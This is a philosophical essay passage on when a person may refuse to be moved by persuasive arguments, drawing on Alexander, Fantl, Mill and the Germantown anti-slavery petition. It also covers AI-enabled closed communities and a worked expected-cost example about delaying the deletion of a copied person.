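Scott Alexander (2013) argues in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that the skill of believing valid arguments would be dangerous for most people. He was responding to a friend in business who had complained that he couldn't find people to hire who had this basic skill. As a young man, Alexander had read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric books on ancient history and found them obviously right. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which persuaded him again. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were equally convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the archaeologists.

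He argues that he should keep his prior opinion because, in some fields, false arguments convince him as often as true ones. He applies this only to carefully constructed arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise trusts his own reasoning.

Fantl allows a person who knows something to remain sure of it, whereas Alexander allows a person who can't tell good arguments from bad ones to keep her opinion as it was, however weak. Alexander doesn't need to claim any knowledge of the Bronze Age himself, but he relies on archaeologists who have that knowledge and did assess the arguments.

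### Trying both on arguments about values

A well-known argument in ethics concludes that a surgeon may kill a healthy visitor and give his organs to five dying patients who each need a different one. Its premises are that five deaths are worse than one, and that most people would turn a runaway tram away from five people and towards one. Philosophers still disagree about exactly where the argument goes wrong.

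If Mara can't find the flaw in the argument, on Fantl's view she can still dismiss the conclusion, because she knows that surgeons mustn't kill their visitors. She has had a lifetime of trusting doctors and being trusted by others, and much less practice with theories about killing and letting die. Alexander's rule also lets her dismiss it if clever arguments about trams could convince her of anything.

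Fantl's permission doesn't extend to the argument for deletion, because Mara probably didn't know that deletion is killing, even if it is. She has no more practice in judging copies by her old feelings about killing than in judging theories of personal identity. Fantl quotes a related point from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. When two people have non-fallacious arguments for opposite sides of a moral question, each finds her own premises more compelling, but this can't show either of them that she is right.

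Alexander's rule applies to her, at least in version B, where the persuader would nearly always have found something to convince her. She may set the argument aside and return to the confidence her old view deserved. Since that view was also poorly supported, she returns to being unsure, and there are no experts on deletion for her to ask.

### What refusal has cost

In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a petition against slavery. They asked their readers whether they would accept being sold as slaves themselves. The local meeting judged the matter too weighty to decide and passed it to a higher meeting, which passed it to a third. The third meeting declined to judge it, and none of the three refuted the petition. The Quakers of Philadelphia forbade their members to own slaves in 1776.

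Other people have rejected an argument because of what it implied. When Mary Wollstonecraft published her defence of the rights of women in 1792, the philosopher Thomas Taylor answered with a parody that extended the same reasoning to animals. He expected readers to find the rights of animals absurd and so to reject the rights of women, but many people now accept both.

A slave owner can't claim Fantl's permission to reject arguments against slavery, because he would have to know that slavery is permissible, and nobody can know a falsehood. But he thinks he knows it, and he can't tell by introspection that he doesn't. Alexander's rule would have done little to correct him in 1688 either, because most learned authorities agreed with him.

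John Stuart Mill based his defence of free discussion on this sort of case. In *On Liberty* (1859) he observed that people admit they are fallible in general but rarely suspect the opinions they feel surest of. He argued that people who prevent others from hearing an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute certainty. Mill considered the objection that people must act on their judgement even though it may be wrong. In a passage that Fantl quotes, he replied that we may presume an opinion true if nobody has refuted it despite having every opportunity, but we may not assume it true in order to prevent its refutation.

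That reply counts more clearly against silencing than against Mara. She can leave the argument unanswered while others discuss it, as Alexander leaves Velikovsky to the archaeologists. But Mill thought that someone who can't answer the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring her own opinion and should suspend judgement. A persuader could exploit that rule by supplying arguments faster than anyone can answer them.

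The historical examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the arguments that their ancestors were wrong to resist and forget most of the ones they rightly ignored. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld Virginia's compulsory sterilisation law by eight votes to one, at a time when many educated people accepted the argument that sterilisation would improve the population. Pierce Butler, the only dissenter, was right, although he published no reasons.

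Another reason against refusal, Ammann argues, is that preventing legitimate value change can itself be a harm. A society that systematically kept people from pursuits that might change what they care about would take away their freedom to shape their own lives. Anyone who wants that freedom for herself has reason to want it for others, particularly if she doesn't know what position in society she will occupy. Ammann also draws on Mill's view that we should keep room to change our minds because we have often been wrong about what is valuable.

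Some of the obstruction Ammann describes is accidental. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, she argues that stating a value precisely, for example as a school grade, directs attention to what the statement covers. Teachers and pupils who attend to grades may stop noticing curiosity, and then nothing reminds them that they cared about it. She expects AI to strengthen the effect. If an assistant suggests hobbies that suit the values George already has, he is less likely to come across one that would give him new values.

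One commenter objected that a person doesn't want her final values to change, so only her views about means should change. On this view, the racist in Dietrich and List's example would have had a reason to avoid his neighbour if he held his racism as a final value.

Mara's own refusal isn't the kind of obstruction Ammann mainly has in mind, since deciding not to be persuaded is one way of shaping one's life. Telling her assistant to keep every argument about copies away from her permanently would come closer, because her later self would have no chance to reconsider.

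### Communities that never have to listen

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described how whole communities might refuse in this way. He asked what could still go wrong if neither AI systems nor a few people seized power and most people did not become poor. He expected AI to make cultural change faster and more frightening, with entertainment and even flirtation designed to work on a particular person. Parents who wanted to protect their children from this would be right to be afraid.

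AI would also make it easy to shield people from opposing ideas. Religious parents who now vet books and films by hand could have thousands of gripping novels that share their values, an excellent mathematics tutor that never mentions evolution, and a system that reads every message their child receives. At present, children from closed communities often do worse at work because of their upbringing. If nobody has to work, that disadvantage disappears. If nobody dies of old age, the elders who made the rules never hand over to anyone else. Shlegeris imagined a Christian homeschooling group in the year 3000 still teaching that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old.

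Some of his friends expected such people to give up these beliefs once they had thought carefully. He thought that people who prize truth-seeking were wrong to expect this of everyone else. In his view, most people would keep a belief central to their identity rather than follow the principle of believing whatever they would believe if better informed, and would switch to another AI if one told them their faith was unfounded.

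A commenter doubted that such communities could keep their members isolated. Unless someone could stop people from ever talking to an honest chatbot, most would eventually meet one, and it could help them leave. Shlegeris answered that, to the community, a chatbot trying to free its members looks much like one trying to take their money. It would be reasonable for parents to have an AI monitor conversations with either. Automated filters raised the same problem for honest people, but here parents choose the filter for their children.

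Someone else suggested that governments or AI companies could design assistants that refuse to help build such walls. Shlegeris found it illiberal for a central authority to decide how everyone must reflect and what they must hear. He pointed out that America already lets parents teach their children at home, and that enforcing such a rule might mean forbidding people to buy the assistants they preferred. A central rule would also replace the different mistakes of many communities with those of a single authority, which in 1688 would probably have protected slavery.

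Neither Fantl's nor Alexander's case supports the wall, because they defend a person's right to stay unconvinced, whereas the elders decide what other people may hear. A narrower rule that guarantees every adult a private way to ask questions and to leave might be easier to defend than a required course of reflection. It would still limit what parents can do, and a child whose tutor has prepared her against every doubt may never want to ask or leave.

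### Between accepting and refusing

Mara could also adopt one of several policies between accepting the argument and rejecting it. Each prevents some mistakes and makes others more likely.

| Policy | Mistake it prevents | Mistake it allows or causes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the argument and act on it | Clinging to a bad value | Whoever searches hardest decides what she values |
| Refuse for good | Losing a good value to a clever argument | She keeps every bad value she has |
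| Accept the argument but delay acting | Acting in the first weeks of conviction | Harm continues if the old value was the bad one |
| Take only steps she can undo | Permanent loss | Small steps can add up, and some choices have no reversible version |
| Ask for the best opposing argument, found with equal effort | Being taken in by a one-sided selection | She may overlook a third view or lean towards one side without knowing it |
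| Consult people who haven't read the argument | Errors that the text itself produces | They share the prejudices of their time and would block most reforms |
| Require stronger evidence for irreversible conclusions | Rare disasters | It favours whatever is already happening |

Mara could let the persuader pause the copy of her brother instead of deleting him. Pausing would save most of the running cost and could be undone, but if he is never restarted, the result is the same as deletion.

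People who haven't read the essay can help her find out how it affected her, though not whether it is right. She could ask 20 of them, without mentioning deletion, whether a person survives wherever her memories do. If three agree, and 15 of another 20 agree after reading the essay, most of the agreement comes from the essay. It may have persuaded them by explaining something or by exploiting something, so she should focus her search for opposing arguments on this premise. She could also ask the copy, who has more at stake than anyone.

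### When a year's delay is worth having

An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is best. Let wrongly deleting the copy count as a loss of 100. If deletion is harmless, keeping him running permanently wastes resources that could have helped somebody else, which counts as a loss of 10, with 1 of that in the first year. Suppose Mara can spend a year looking for opposing arguments and consulting other people, and that her verdict will then be right nine times in ten, whether or not deletion is harmless.

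Let *p* be the probability that deletion is harmless. If it is, waiting costs 1 when the verdict is right and 10 when it is wrong, which averages 1.9. If deletion is killing, there is a one in ten chance of a mistake that costs 100, which averages 10. The expected costs are therefore

$$\text{accept: } 100(1-p), \qquad \text{refuse: } 10p, \qquad \text{wait: } 1.9p + 10(1-p)$$

The formula for waiting assumes that she follows the verdict. But after a year, deleting would save only 9 units of waste, so it is worth the risk only if she is by then more than 100/109, or about 92 per cent, sure that it is harmless. This threshold quantifies the policy of requiring more for irreversible conclusions. If she begins at 50 per cent, a favourable verdict raises her confidence to only 90 per cent, so she keeps the copy and loses as much by waiting as by refusing.

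| Probability that deletion is harmless | Accept now | Refuse for good | Wait a year, then apply the 92% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 20 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Waiting beats both alternatives when the probability is between about 55 and 98 per cent. Suppose Mara starts at 50 per cent. With the rates used earlier, her probability rises to 80 per cent if an argument picked at random convinces her, but to barely more than 50 if the argument was picked as the most persuasive of 1,000. If her friend's argument in version A counts roughly as a random one, she should wait a year and may then allow the deletion. In version B she should keep the copy, unless her enquiry gives the right answer more than nine times in ten.

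All of this depends on what happens during the year. If she spends it rereading the persuader's text, she will conclude "harmless" whether or not that is true, and waiting is then slightly worse than accepting at once. A delay is useful only if it gives her evidence that would have been different had the argument been wrong.

The essay can also influence the figures Mara uses for the harm each outcome would do. Now that she is convinced, she will think 100 is far too high for deleting a copy, and lowering it makes deletion look better. It would have been better if she had written the figures down before she read the essay. Since she didn't, someone who hasn't read it could set them.

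Waiting worked well in this example because keeping the copy does little harm. Suppose instead that a woman who eats fish reads an argument that fish suffer, and gives it only a 10 per cent chance of being right. Another year of eating fish would do 20 units of harm if the argument is right, and a year without fish would do 1 unit if it is wrong. The expected harm is therefore 2 units if she continues and 0.9 if she stops, so she should stop for now, although she thinks the argument is probably mistaken. A persuader can abuse this reasoning by exaggerating the suffering, since an essay that claims a million times as much is no harder to write. She should therefore be at least as suspicious of the claimed stakes as of the conclusion.

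Each time a Quaker meeting passed the Germantown petition to a higher meeting, it in effect decided to keep the people its members enslaved in slavery, though it may have thought it was only postponing a decision. The Quakers took 88 years to reverse this.
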